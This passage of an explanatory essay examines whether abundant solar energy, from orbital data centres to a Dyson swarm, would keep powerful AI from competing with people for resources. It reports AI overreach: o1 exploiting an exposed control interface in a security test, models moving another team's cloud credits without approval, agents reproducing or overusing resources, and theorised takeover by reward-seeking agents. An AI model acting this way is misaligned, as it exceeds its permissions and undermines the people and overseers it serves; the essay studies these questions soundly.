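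An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, so it needs about two square metres of solar panel and half a square metre of radiator. The heat starts in a piece of silicon the size of a large postage stamp, and pipes have to spread it over roughly 600 times that area. Raising the radiator's temperature from 330 K to 363 K cuts the area needed by about a third, but chips become less reliable as they heat up.

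Engineers know how to do all this. The International Space Station sheds heat through ammonia radiators, but its main cooling system handles only about 70 kilowatts. Shedding a gigawatt would mean handling about 14,000 times as much heat, and rockets would have to carry up all the radiators.

### Faults, repairs and links

Google's study of orbital computing, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, includes the first published radiation test of a modern AI accelerator. The researchers aimed a proton beam at one of Google's chips. A shielded chip in the proposed orbit would absorb about 750 rads (a unit of radiation dose) over five years. The tested chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, but radiation caused no permanent failure at doses up to 15,000 rads.

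Radiation also flips bits without anyone noticing. Google's researchers measured about one such silent error per 17 rads, or nine a year for each chip. A gigawatt would run about 1.4 million 700-watt chips, which at that rate would together make an error every two and a half seconds. This is probably tolerable for answering questions, because it spoils about one answer in three million. Training is more sensitive to errors, since thousands of chips exchange numbers for weeks, and the researchers say it needs further study.

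A technician can replace a dead chip on the ground, but in orbit the simplest remedy is to launch spares. This is expensive because chips cost far more than the electricity they use. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* prices an H100 chip at $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000 each, enough chips to use a kilowatt cost $50,000, or $10,000 a year over five years. Google's researchers put the electricity for a US data centre at $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year. Carrying 10 percent more chips as spares would therefore cost $1,000 per kilowatt per year, more than some data centres pay for electricity.

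The chips also have to exchange data at about 10 trillion bits per second per link, but commercial laser links between satellites carry at most a hundredth of that. Google proposes flying satellites very close together, because a laser beam spreads with distance. Its sample cluster has 81 satellites within a circle 1 km in radius, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes stringing computers and panels along a tether, with 2 to 20 megawatts on each. Fifty of the largest would total a gigawatt. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by building the panel, computer and radiator as one piece, with copper wires half a metre long in place of lasers.

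Sending text to Earth is comparatively easy. If each of 1.4 million chips produced 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four bytes per token, the total would be about 45 billion bits per second. A NASA experiment sent 200 billion bits per second from orbit by laser in 2023. Video and training data would need far more bandwidth, and clouds block lasers, so operators would need many ground stations.

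### The launch price at which orbit matches the ground

The figure that people quote most often is $200 per kilogram, from Google's study. It rests on a narrow comparison between the cost of launching a kilowatt of solar-powered satellite and the cost of buying a kilowatt of electricity on the ground:

launch cost per kilowatt per year = launch price per kg × kg per kilowatt ÷ years of service

A recent Starlink satellite weighs about 20 kg for each kilowatt its panels produce and lasts about five years. SpaceX expects its data-centre satellites to weigh less than 10 kg per kilowatt of computing.

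| Launch price per kg | Where the price comes from | Yearly cost per kilowatt at 20 kg | Yearly cost per kilowatt at 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,600 | Google's figure for the Falcon 9 rocket | $14,700 | $7,200 |
| $500 | Cited by Starcloud's chief executive in March 2026 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $200 | Google's projection for the mid-2030s | $810 | $400 |
| $100 | SpaceX's target for its Starship rocket | $400 | $200 |
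| $30 | Starcloud's lowest assumption | $120 | $60 |

With the heavier satellite, launch costs would equal the cost of the cheapest American electricity at a launch price of about $140 per kilogram, and the most expensive at about $740. Google gets to $200 per kilogram by assuming that launch prices keep falling by a fifth each time the total mass launched doubles. Reaching that price would take about 180 Starship launches a year, each carrying 200 tonnes.

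A launch price of $200 per kilogram would not make the whole data centre as cheap as one on the ground, because the satellite also has to be built. If construction cost $1,000 per kilogram without the chips, a satellite weighing 10 kg per kilowatt would add $2,000 per kilowatt a year over five years, five times its launch cost. A ground data centre also needs buildings and cooling equipment, but those last much longer than five years. Google's researchers say they have not done a full economic analysis. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) reviews four independent cost models. Computing in orbit costs about 50 percent more than on the ground in the most favourable model and over three times as much in the least favourable.

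Free sunlight also saves only the cost of electricity, which is between 5 and 23 percent of the combined cost of chips and power if chips cost $10,000 per kilowatt per year. SpaceX's better argument is that orbit should shorten the wait for power, since a satellite needs no connection to an overloaded grid.

### Where the projects stand in late 2026

In November 2025, the American start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 chip on a satellite weighing about 60 kg. The Next Web reports that Google and the satellite company Planet Labs plan to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and that Blue Origin has applied to the FCC for 51,600 data-centre satellites. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced a computing platform for SpaceX's satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

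SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it applied to launch up to a million satellites, a system it now calls Starmind. The FCC's public notice (2026) quotes the company describing this as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) gives the first design as 20 metres tall and 70 metres wide. Even if panels filled the whole rectangle, a million satellites would generate less than 480 gigawatts, about one part in 800 trillion of the Sun's output.

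The FCC granted the licence on 25 November 2026. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The licence requires no bond. Canales adds that the FCC accepted the plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 km, while SpaceX's layout puts nearly all of them higher. Canales, who used to work at Viasat, expects a pilot fleet at most. Viasat had objected to the licence, and the FCC rejected its objection.

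In its prospectus, SpaceX says that it could begin launching these satellites as early as 2028, with a goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year. That would require putting about a million tonnes into orbit each year, 135 times as much as the company had launched in its whole history up to March 2026. At 100 tonnes per Starship, that is 10,000 launches a year. Canales counts about 145 launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared so far. If all of them carried data-centre satellites, they would add 1.45 gigawatts a year.

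Rocket fuel is a smaller obstacle than launch frequency. In *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, ekavc estimates that one Starship launch burns methane containing about 14 gigawatt-hours of energy. The 100 tonnes of satellites it carries would generate 10 megawatts, enough to produce that much energy in about two months. But SpaceX lacks a rocket that flies many times a day, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a record of space launches, told Scientific American that SpaceX would probably make it work, but not as fast as some of its fans think. SpaceX warns in its own prospectus that orbital computing relies on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable.

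Even complete success would keep AI near Earth. Google's researchers think the dawn–dusk band of low orbits could hold terawatts of computing. That is comparable to the 21 terawatts people use today, but far short of the billionfold increase Schmidhuber has in mind.

### Taking Mercury apart

A Dyson swarm would need far more material than rockets could lift from Earth. The best-known plan for building one, *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, would take the material from Mercury, which is rich in metal, lies close to the Sun and has no air to slow a launch. Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford University, were studying how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and their swarm would power the launch of probes to every galaxy within reach. The six hours in the title are how long the Sun's full output would take to supply the energy for those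 launches.

Machines on Mercury would mine rock, make solar collectors and fling them into orbit with electromagnetic launchers. The collectors would beam power back, which would let the machines mine faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the following:

- Collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, and a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet.
- Turning rock into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
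- Half of Mercury's mass is suitable, enough for a sphere of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun weighing 3.9 kg per square metre.
- Robots do all the work and copy themselves as fast as the energy allows.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how strong the feedback is. Sunlight at Mercury averages 9,090 watts per square metre, of which 303 watts go into lifting material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram takes 9 million joules, so one square metre of collector lifts about 1,060 kg a year. Half of that is usable, enough for 135 square metres of new collector at 3.9 kg per square metre. Over five years, each square metre provides material for 675 more. The table starts with 1 square kilometre and assumes each five-year batch is finished before the next begins.

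| Years | Collectors (km²) | Usable power (watts) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 × 10⁹ | three large reactors |
| 5 | 675 | 2 × 10¹² | a tenth of world energy use |
| 10 | 460,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 66 times world energy use |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁷ | five times the sunlight reaching Earth |
| 25 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²³ | a thousandth of the Sun's output |
| 30 | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | a third of the Sun's output |

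In Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, dismantling the planet takes 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. The result is not very sensitive to the assumed efficiencies. If each square metre of collector supplied enough energy to build only a tenth as many new ones, the work would take about 46 years. But if processing took 20 years instead of five, it would take about a century.

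Heat would probably slow the final stage. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Doing so in four years would take 1.4 × 10²² watts, and if 1 percent of that power heated the ground, the surface would reach about 2,400 K, above the melting point of iron. Keeping the surface below 1,000 K would stretch the work to more than a century.

The finished swarm would also be hard to cool. A complete shell at Mercury's distance would settle at around 630 K, far too hot for today's chips. To radiate all the Sun's energy at 330 K, the outermost radiators would have to be 1.4 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so the same half of Mercury's material would have to cover 13 times the area.

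### What energy does not supply

This plan depends most on the assumption that robots can copy themselves completely. At SpaceX's goal of a million tonnes a year from Earth, delivering the mass of the swarm would take 165 trillion years. Even if the robots made 99 percent of it on Mercury, importing the rest would take 1.65 trillion years. To finish in about 30 years, they could import no more than about one part in five trillion, so they would have to make practically everything on Mercury, including the chips that control them.

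Making computer chips from rock and sunlight is very hard. Chip factories start from silicon with fewer than one foreign atom in a billion and add small, exact amounts of other elements. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest features on leading AI chips, using parts from thousands of suppliers. A billion times more sunlight makes refining copper or building those machines cheaper for whoever already has the equipment, but it doesn't replace the equipment.

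The same shortages would affect the nearer plans. SpaceX names chip manufacturing, data-centre infrastructure and power generation as the main constraints on AI, and moving to orbit eases only the last two. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would take over 140 million 700-watt chips annually. SpaceX has started a project with Tesla and Intel called Terafab, which is meant to eventually produce a terawatt of computing hardware each year. When SpaceX filed the prospectus, it had agreed only a general framework with Tesla, without a budget or timetable. SpaceX also wants to build an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon. Launching from there would avoid the climb out of Earth's gravity, but the factories supplying the launcher would need the same long list of parts.

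More power doesn't shorten every delay. The BepiColombo probe left Earth in 2018 on a route to Mercury lasting about eight years, and no spacecraft has ever landed there intact. More fuel would shorten the trip, but engineers would still need time to send machines, learn from their failures and send better ones.

### The years before abundance

This work has to begin on Earth, because the chips, rockets and first robots come from factories that use Earth's electricity, water and metals. In the meantime, AI runs on the ground. SpaceX says that demand for computing already puts "unsustainable strains" on power grids and the environment, and proposes moving computing into orbit as the remedy. ekavc points out that the company's data centres run largely on natural gas.

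The world's data centres draw about 55 gigawatts on average. At 15 percent growth, they add about 8 gigawatts a year, more than five times what 145 Starship launches could put in orbit. Even if SpaceX reached 145 launches of data-centre satellites in 2028 and doubled the number every two years, new satellites would not cover each year's growth in demand until about 2037, when SpaceX would be launching about 3,300 Starships a year. Total demand would by then be about 256 gigawatts. Satellites would supply about 108 of those, and data centres on Earth would draw the other 148, or 2.7 times what they do now. If launches doubled every year instead, demand on the ground would peak in about 2031, at around 90 gigawatts. If launches doubled every two years and satellites wore out after five, the peak would come a little later than 2037 and be a little higher than 148 gigawatts.

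So even if the move to orbit succeeds, demand on the ground could rise for years first. The peaks are far below the 1,200 terawatts at which waste heat becomes a serious problem, but tens of extra gigawatts are enough to strain power grids.

The best reply from supporters of the argument from abundant energy is that advanced AI would greatly speed up the work, and that even an unfinished swarm would be enough. In the table above, collectors near Mercury supply 66 times the world's present energy use after ten years. The starting square kilometre would weigh about 4,000 tonnes, or 40 Starship loads, not counting the factories and the fuel for the trip. If machines could copy themselves from raw rock, space might within a decade or two provide more energy than Earth could ever use, without anyone having to give up much.

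But machines that can copy themselves on Mercury could do so sooner and more easily in Nevada, where air, water, roads and spare parts are at hand, so their owners would have good reason to expand on Earth first. If energy use on Earth then doubled every year, it would reach the 1,200-terawatt mark in about six years, before the first two batches of collectors were finished.

Those owners' demand for Earth's resources would depend partly on whether they had rivals. Doubling the first shipment to Mercury finishes the swarm only about six months sooner, so a builder with no competitors would gain little by stripping Earth to speed up the work. But if two builders were racing, a six-month lead would give one twice as many collectors as the other for as long as the growth lasted.

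## Whether AI demand for energy would level off

A powerful AI would leave some of the Sun's energy for others only if its demand levelled off, however large the supply. Demand for a resource is satiable if, beyond some finite amount, more of it is worth nothing to the user. Most people's demand for table salt is satiable, since they wouldn't take home a tonne of it even for free. An AI with satiable demand might find all the energy it needs in a small part of the solar system. If its demand is insatiable, a larger supply only delays competition, because steady growth would eventually use up even the Sun's whole output.

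Diminishing returns are different from satiation. A second lamp adds less to a room than the first, and a tenth adds very little, but the added value may never fall to zero. A user that gives up almost nothing by taking more resources will take them even for a tiny gain.

### A model of an AI that nobody can stop

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a simple model of what satiation changes. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, starts from a "jungle" economy, in which power decides who gets what and nobody needs to trade. The basic version assumes the following:

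- Each person has a strength between 0 and 1 and can take everything that anyone weaker holds.
- Taking costs nothing, and the weak cannot join forces.
- A single AI starts with no resources but is stronger than every human.
- The total amount of resources is fixed.

If the AI would still gain from one more unit of energy when it already holds every other unit, the only equilibrium is for it to take everything. If more energy stops being useful to it at some smaller amount, it takes that amount and leaves the rest.

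What the AI leaves may not do most people much good. Suppose people hold 60 of 100 units, nobody holds the other 40, and the AI wants 30. The model doesn't require the AI to take the unclaimed units first. The strongest people can also take whatever it leaves from everyone else by the same rule.

Gans also explains why an AI's demand for resources might seem to have a limit, then grow as its technology improves. A paperclip factory can use only certain metals, so at first the AI has no use for wood or farmland. But it can invest some of its resources in technology that makes more resources usable. If investing θ units makes r(θ) units usable, the AI keeps investing until one more unit invested makes only one more unit usable.

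In a later version, the AI has to use up resources to become stronger. Reaching strength y uses c(y) and lets the AI take what everyone weaker than y holds. Suppose everyone holds the same amount, human resources add up to 1, and c(y) = y². The AI's net gain is then y − y², which is largest at y = ½, so it overpowers the weaker half of humanity and leaves the stronger half alone. If reaching a given strength uses only a quarter as much, the net gain is y − y²/4, which keeps rising up to y = 1, so the AI takes everything.

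In the model, diminishing returns don't change the AI's choice. The AI gains power by using up the same resource it is trying to get, so as long as having more is worth anything to it, it chooses whatever leaves it with the most. It would leave people's resources alone only if its demand stopped completely or if overpowering them used up too much of the resource. The model probably understates how much that would use up, because in reality the weak do join forces.

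### Why an indifferent AI would still use Earth

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model built partly to test such claims.

The model divides the universe into regions, and a single agent acts in all of them, drawing on a common pool of resources. The agent scores each outcome by adding up how much it values the final state of each region, and it picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns all the resources it uses, plus some extra, such as building solar panels that generate more energy than was used to make them.

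Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region and can get more resources from it than it uses to get them. If the extra resources would let the agent achieve a better outcome elsewhere, every optimal plan uses that region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. An agent wants as many 1s as possible outside the region where people live and is indifferent to what happens inside it. If there are at least as many 0s outside that region as bits inside it, every optimal plan burns all the bits inside, or all but one.

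In this model, a larger universe contains more fuel but also gives the agent more to do with it, which Tipler's argument doesn't account for. Suppose the human region has 1,000 bits. If there are only 10 zeros elsewhere, the agent needs 10 units of energy and has no use for the other 990 bits. If there are a million zeros elsewhere, it has a use for every bit it can burn.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore say that Tipler would have to show not only that energy is available elsewhere, but also that the agent would lose more than it gained by stripping Earth, which they find hard to believe. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and that its living matter holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, or about ten days of sunlight.

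The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that the agent finds the best plan without error and that nobody of comparable power opposes it. They also assume that only the final state counts, so delay doesn't matter and any gain is worth collecting eventually. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system can maximise perfectly, and that their model handles competition between several powerful agents for the same resources poorly. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, lists their paper among several attempts to formalise the idea that power helps with a wide variety of goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in that idea, but warns that it may predict little, because there isn't always a way to rank an agent's options.

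If the agent can already achieve everything it values without Earth, the result no longer applies. The agent then has no reason to take Earth's resources or to spare them.

### The case for contentment

Noah Smith hopes that an AI could make itself content, which goes against a standard assumption in economics called "local nonsatiation". Under this assumption, however much people have, some slightly different bundle of goods would suit them better. Smith argues, in the post that Marginal Revolution quotes, that the assumption fails for an AI that can rewrite its utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome. Such an AI could give itself a bliss point, a state that it can reach and has no wish to improve on. He suggests letting a fairly smart AI edit its own goals as a safety technique, because it may turn itself into a "harmless stoner".

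He sees a similar trend among people. As societies have become richer, he writes, their consumption of goods has levelled off and they have spent more on services, so they burden natural resources less.

The evidence that demand levels off with wealth is stronger for goods such as furniture than for energy. The average American uses nearly four times as much energy as the average person worldwide, so if energy demand levels off with wealth, it does so at a high level. Services need energy too, and a shift from buying goods to using AI would increase demand for electricity. Even very rich people can eat only so much and have only 24 hours in a day. An AI may not have comparable limits, because it can use more energy to run more copies of itself.

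An AI might also be less dangerous even if it always wanted more energy. Suppose its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its energy supply, so that each doubling is worth the same. Suppose also that it can attempt a takeover that would double its supply if it succeeded and cut it to a billionth if it failed. Success would raise its satisfaction by ln 2, or 0.69, and failure would lower it by ln(10⁹), or 20.7, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 97 percent. An AI that valued every joule equally would make the attempt at any chance above 50 percent.

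Steeply diminishing returns could therefore prevent conflict while people could still resist. They would give much less protection against an AI that was sure to win, because it would risk nothing by fighting for even a small gain.

### Why a contented AI might still expand

An AI deciding whether to rewrite its goals has to judge the change by its current goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that a system built to make paperclips would resist such a change because it would foresee that the change would lead to fewer paperclips. By that reasoning, the system would also reject the contentment that Smith proposes.

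Smith's idea fits better with an AI that cares about its own reward signal, the score that developers use to train it. Such an AI could set the score to its maximum and want nothing else, but it would then have that score to protect. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes how a reward-seeking agent could take over the world, neutralise every intelligent threat, including people, and give itself maximal reward for the rest of its existence.

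The same problem affects other bounded goals. Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep one lamp lit, and it values success at 1 and failure at 0. It starts with a 1 percent chance of failure, and each doubling of its guards, spare parts and backup power halves that chance. Its expected score rises from 0.99 to 0.995, then 0.9975, but never reaches 1. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* similarly lists an AI whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed, alongside AIs that make paperclips or diamonds, as minds that may share the same strategies. Gans cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips and uses ever more computing power to check its count.

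These gains shrink quickly. The tenth doubling brings the lamp's keeper to about a thousand times its original resources but adds only 0.00001. If taking people's electricity carried even a small risk of provoking someone to break the lamp, the keeper would do better to leave them alone.

Developers could also build an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99 percent chance of success. The economist Herbert Simon suggested this approach, called satisficing, in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would be safe, since one good-enough plan is to build a powerful assistant that does not stop at good enough. Yudkowsky agrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the easiest option for such an AI might be to build "non-lazy genies". It might also rewrite its own code to be less lazy.

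Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, gives two good replies to this in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*. He argues that a proper assistant would also have to respect its maker's other goals, and that the maker might weigh the side effects before launching it. He favours AIs with several goals that each have a healthy range, as body temperature does.

Gans replies that an AI would not seize resources, because it could not control the specialised AI it would need to do so. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. This specialist would be stronger than the first AI and have different goals, so it would keep whatever it seized. Foreseeing this, the first AI would never switch it on and would have to get its resources by trade. Gans acknowledges that the argument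 fails if an AI can make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals, because it would then not need a separate specialist.

### Which AIs people build and copy

Yudkowsky's simplest argument depends on what AI companies want. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a 1-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. Companies want systems that can cure cancer or make scientific discoveries, and he thinks training them on harder problems makes them pursue their goals harder.

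His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The test required o1 to break into a program, but a fault in the testing software kept the program from starting. o1 scanned the network and found a control interface that the testers had accidentally left open. After failing to repair the program, it started a new copy with a command that printed the answer.

This is good evidence of persistence, but weaker evidence of unlimited wants. o1 was trying to get a single piece of text, and the account that Yudkowsky quotes describes no attempt to gather anything more. Yudkowsky also argues that training may give an AI perhaps a hundred different wants, and that if even one of them has no limit, the AI will always benefit from a little more energy. How often training produces such a want is an empirical question.

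Even if most AIs were content, a few ambitious ones could eventually account for most of the demand. Suppose there are a million AIs and only one copies itself, with its copies doubling in number every year. After 20 years, the copies are about as numerous as all the other AIs. After 30 years, they outnumber the others by a thousand to one, and if each AI uses the same amount of power, total demand has grown a thousandfold. Schmidhuber's prediction that physical resources will determine which AIs multiply follows the same logic.

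The contented majority could prevent this by stopping the copier while they still vastly outnumbered it. They would need to notice it and be willing to act, and an AI that wants nothing beyond its own small supply may not bother. Digital copies can be exact, so contentment need not fade over the generations, but every developer would first have to build contented AIs.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ran a simple simulation in which language model agents moved around a 30-by-30 grid and collected energy. Staying still used 1 unit per step, moving used 2, and producing an offspring took 150. The agents' instructions described the world and the available actions but set no goal. With plentiful energy, agents running on GPT-4o mini reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami tested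 only this small model because unlimited growth made their computing bill too high.

Another experiment capped the population at 60. Agents running on GPT-4.1 mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could not reproduce further, but agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring. The models were trained on a great deal of human writing about life and survival, and their list of actions included reproduction, so the growth may reflect how the models interpreted the task.

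### Whether language models stop at a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models stop when they have enough. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each made ten attempts at each of four simple management tasks, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest scores, and replied with one or two numbers.

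| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both sometimes pushed one level far beyond its target |
| Diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units per step between two totals | Both tended to feed one total and neglect the other |
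| Renewable resource | Harvest food without stunting its regrowth | Claude took too much, GPT took too little |

In the worst published run of the two-target task, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly at first, then began making each addition to the second level 5 units larger than the last. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, and the level was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. Under the scoring rule, that step earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for overshooting. The model kept increasing its additions even though it had access to both scores.

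The diminishing-returns task produced a similar pattern. In one run, Claude put all 10 units into the first total at every step from the eleventh onwards, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last 10 units would have earned nearly seven times as much in the second total. A hint about the need for balance improved the results, but some failures remained.

Both models clearly understood the tasks, since they often did well for dozens of steps. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that once a model went wrong, it usually did not recover. One possible explanation is that training leaves models with a tendency to maximise. Another is that a model starts to copy its own recent answers, so rising numbers lead to more rising numbers. This would also explain the runs in which GPT-4o mini kept repeating the harvests 2, 3, 4 while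 food went to waste.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give an overall failure rate, and much stronger models now exist. Their results are a reason to doubt that a language model will stay within a limit just because its instructions contain one, but they are not good evidence that models have a drive to acquire resources.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) came closer to testing for that in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten newer models realistic office tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as moving cloud-computing credits out of another team's budget without approval. The models took the shortcut, or a similar one, in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent). Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. Telling a model that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the legitimate route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

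This partly supports the argument from abundant energy, because the models mostly overreached when they could not finish the job otherwise. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In its simplest setup, Gemini 2.0 Flash committed an average of 8.5 transgressions when resources were scarce and still committed 2.7 when they were plentiful.

Agents seem to seek few extra resources when they have no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), no agent asked for more capabilities in any of 18 runs. Once given a task, agents often use more than they need. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 15.4 percent of the problems users reported involved agents running on without progress and 9.1 percent involved excessive use of resources, while only 4.5 percent involved agents stopping too early. Users may be quicker to complain about a large bill than about an unfinished job,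 but that bias would have to be strong to explain the whole difference.

If today's agents use energy mainly because someone has given them work, total demand depends on how much work people and companies want done.

### A buyer for every watt

Carl Shulman has estimated how much work AI could do with the million watts per person that he thinks Earth could sustain. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, the arithmetic is:

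- 5 percent of 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight ÷ 8 billion people = 1.25 million watts each, which he rounds to 1 megawatt
- 1 megawatt ÷ 20 watts, the power of a human brain = 50,000 brain-equivalents per person

Each of these would be an AI doing the work of a skilled professional on hardware as efficient as a brain. At $100 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, each would do $876,000 worth of work, and 50,000 of them would do about $44 billion worth. (Shulman says more than $50 billion, which would take a wage of about $114 an hour.)

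The estimate is generous, because the 1 percent mark for waste heat allows only 150 kilowatts per person and today's hardware is far less efficient than a brain. Shulman thinks an Nvidia H100 may match a brain's computing power, but it draws 700 watts, so a megawatt would run about 1,400 of them. With 150 kilowatts and H100 chips, each person would still have an enormous workforce of about 210 brain-equivalents.

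At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a 20-watt equivalent of a human brain for an hour costs 0.2 cents. If an hour of its work sells for $100, that is 50,000 times the price of the electricity. As long as the work is worth more than the power and equipment it takes, someone has a reason to buy more power, even if no AI wants anything for itself.

Some uses of computing run into limits. Shulman says that even a trillionfold larger economy might extend local weather forecasts by only another week or so. But computers no longer needed for forecasting can be used to develop medicines or design bridges. More thinking time also keeps improving results on some of today's hardest tasks. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 24 hours to speed up the software that AI itself runs on. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agents were still finding improvements in the last 12 hours.

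The price of AI work would fall as the supply grew, so demand for energy could level off when the price no longer covered the cost of the electricity. How soon that happened would depend on how fast the price fell. According to Shulman, each doubling of the world's computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15 percent, so the price of a unit of computing fell by about 43 percent. At that rate, the price of an hour's work would fall from $100 to 0.2 cents after between 19 and 20 doublings, or with roughly 750,000 times as much computing power.

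Suppose the $100 price holds when 10 million brain-equivalents are at work, using 200 megawatts. Ignoring the cost of chips, energy demand would level off at about 150 terawatts, seven times the world's present energy use. But Shulman expects revenue to grow much faster once AI can replace people at most tasks, because past computers did only a small part of the work and the rest of the economy did not keep up. If each doubling of computing doubled revenue, the price would not fall, and demand would keep growing until something other than a falling price stopped it.

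Cheaper energy would raise the level at which demand stops growing. Even if the price of computing kept falling as fast as it has in the past, cutting the cost of electricity from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would increase final demand about 18-fold, to roughly 2,700 terawatts. That is more than twice the level at which waste heat on Earth becomes a serious problem.

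## How AI could bid land and electricity away from people

A town's electricity supply can double while its households end up with less. Suppose the households use all 100 megawatts of the town's supply and pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. New power stations then raise the supply to 200 megawatts, and a data centre opens that can profit at any price up to 50 cents. The price rises until demand matches supply. If that happens at 20 cents, and households respond by using 30 percent less, they get 70 megawatts and the data centre gets 130, while the households' total bill rises by 40 percent.

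The data centre gets most of the power because it can earn more from each kilowatt-hour than households are willing to pay. In *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job*, Poleg expects very capable software to outbid people for energy in the same way, because every extra unit would bring its owners some profit, power or security. He writes that land, food and energy have historically gone to the most productive people, even when that meant a less fair distribution.

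### Land rent and the rebound effect

Land rent is what an owner can charge for the use of land, apart from any buildings, crops or machines on it. The highest bid comes from whoever has the most left after paying for everything else. If a field brings in $800 a year and seed, fuel and labour cost $650, a farmer can pay up to $150 in rent. If a solar company offers $1,000 for the same field, a tenant farmer has to match that or leave, while a farmer who owns the field can take the solar company's money.

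*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) separates resources that an economy can reproduce, such as chips, robots and power plants, from those in fixed supply, such as land, minerals and solar radiation. When chips are expensive, companies make more of them, whereas a high price for land mostly enriches its owners.

The rebound effect is the increase in use that follows when energy, or something made with it, becomes cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were leading Britain to burn more coal. AI may be a current example. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Many users moved on to heavier tasks, such as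 generating video or running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Without that shift, the number of tasks would have had to grow 15-fold to use as much electricity. Some of the growth in electricity use came from better models and would have happened without cheaper computing.

A rebound does not always raise land rents. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy in which people buy AI services, land and everything else:

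total land rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

Suppose people value land and everything else equally, and the economy has 100 units of resources other than land. AI services take 40 of those units, so land rent is 60. The price of AI services then falls by 90 percent. If people use five times as much of them, AI services take 20 units, and the money people save pushes land rent up to 80. If people use 15 times as much, AI services take 60 units and land rent falls to 40.

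AI services need no land in Song's model. If they ran on fields of solar panels, a strong rebound would also increase the demand for land, which could reverse the result.

### What half an acre could run

The physicist Casey Handmer, who runs the solar-fuel company Terraform Industries, estimated how much land AI would need in an interview with Patel, in *China is killing the US on energy*. The calculation has four steps:

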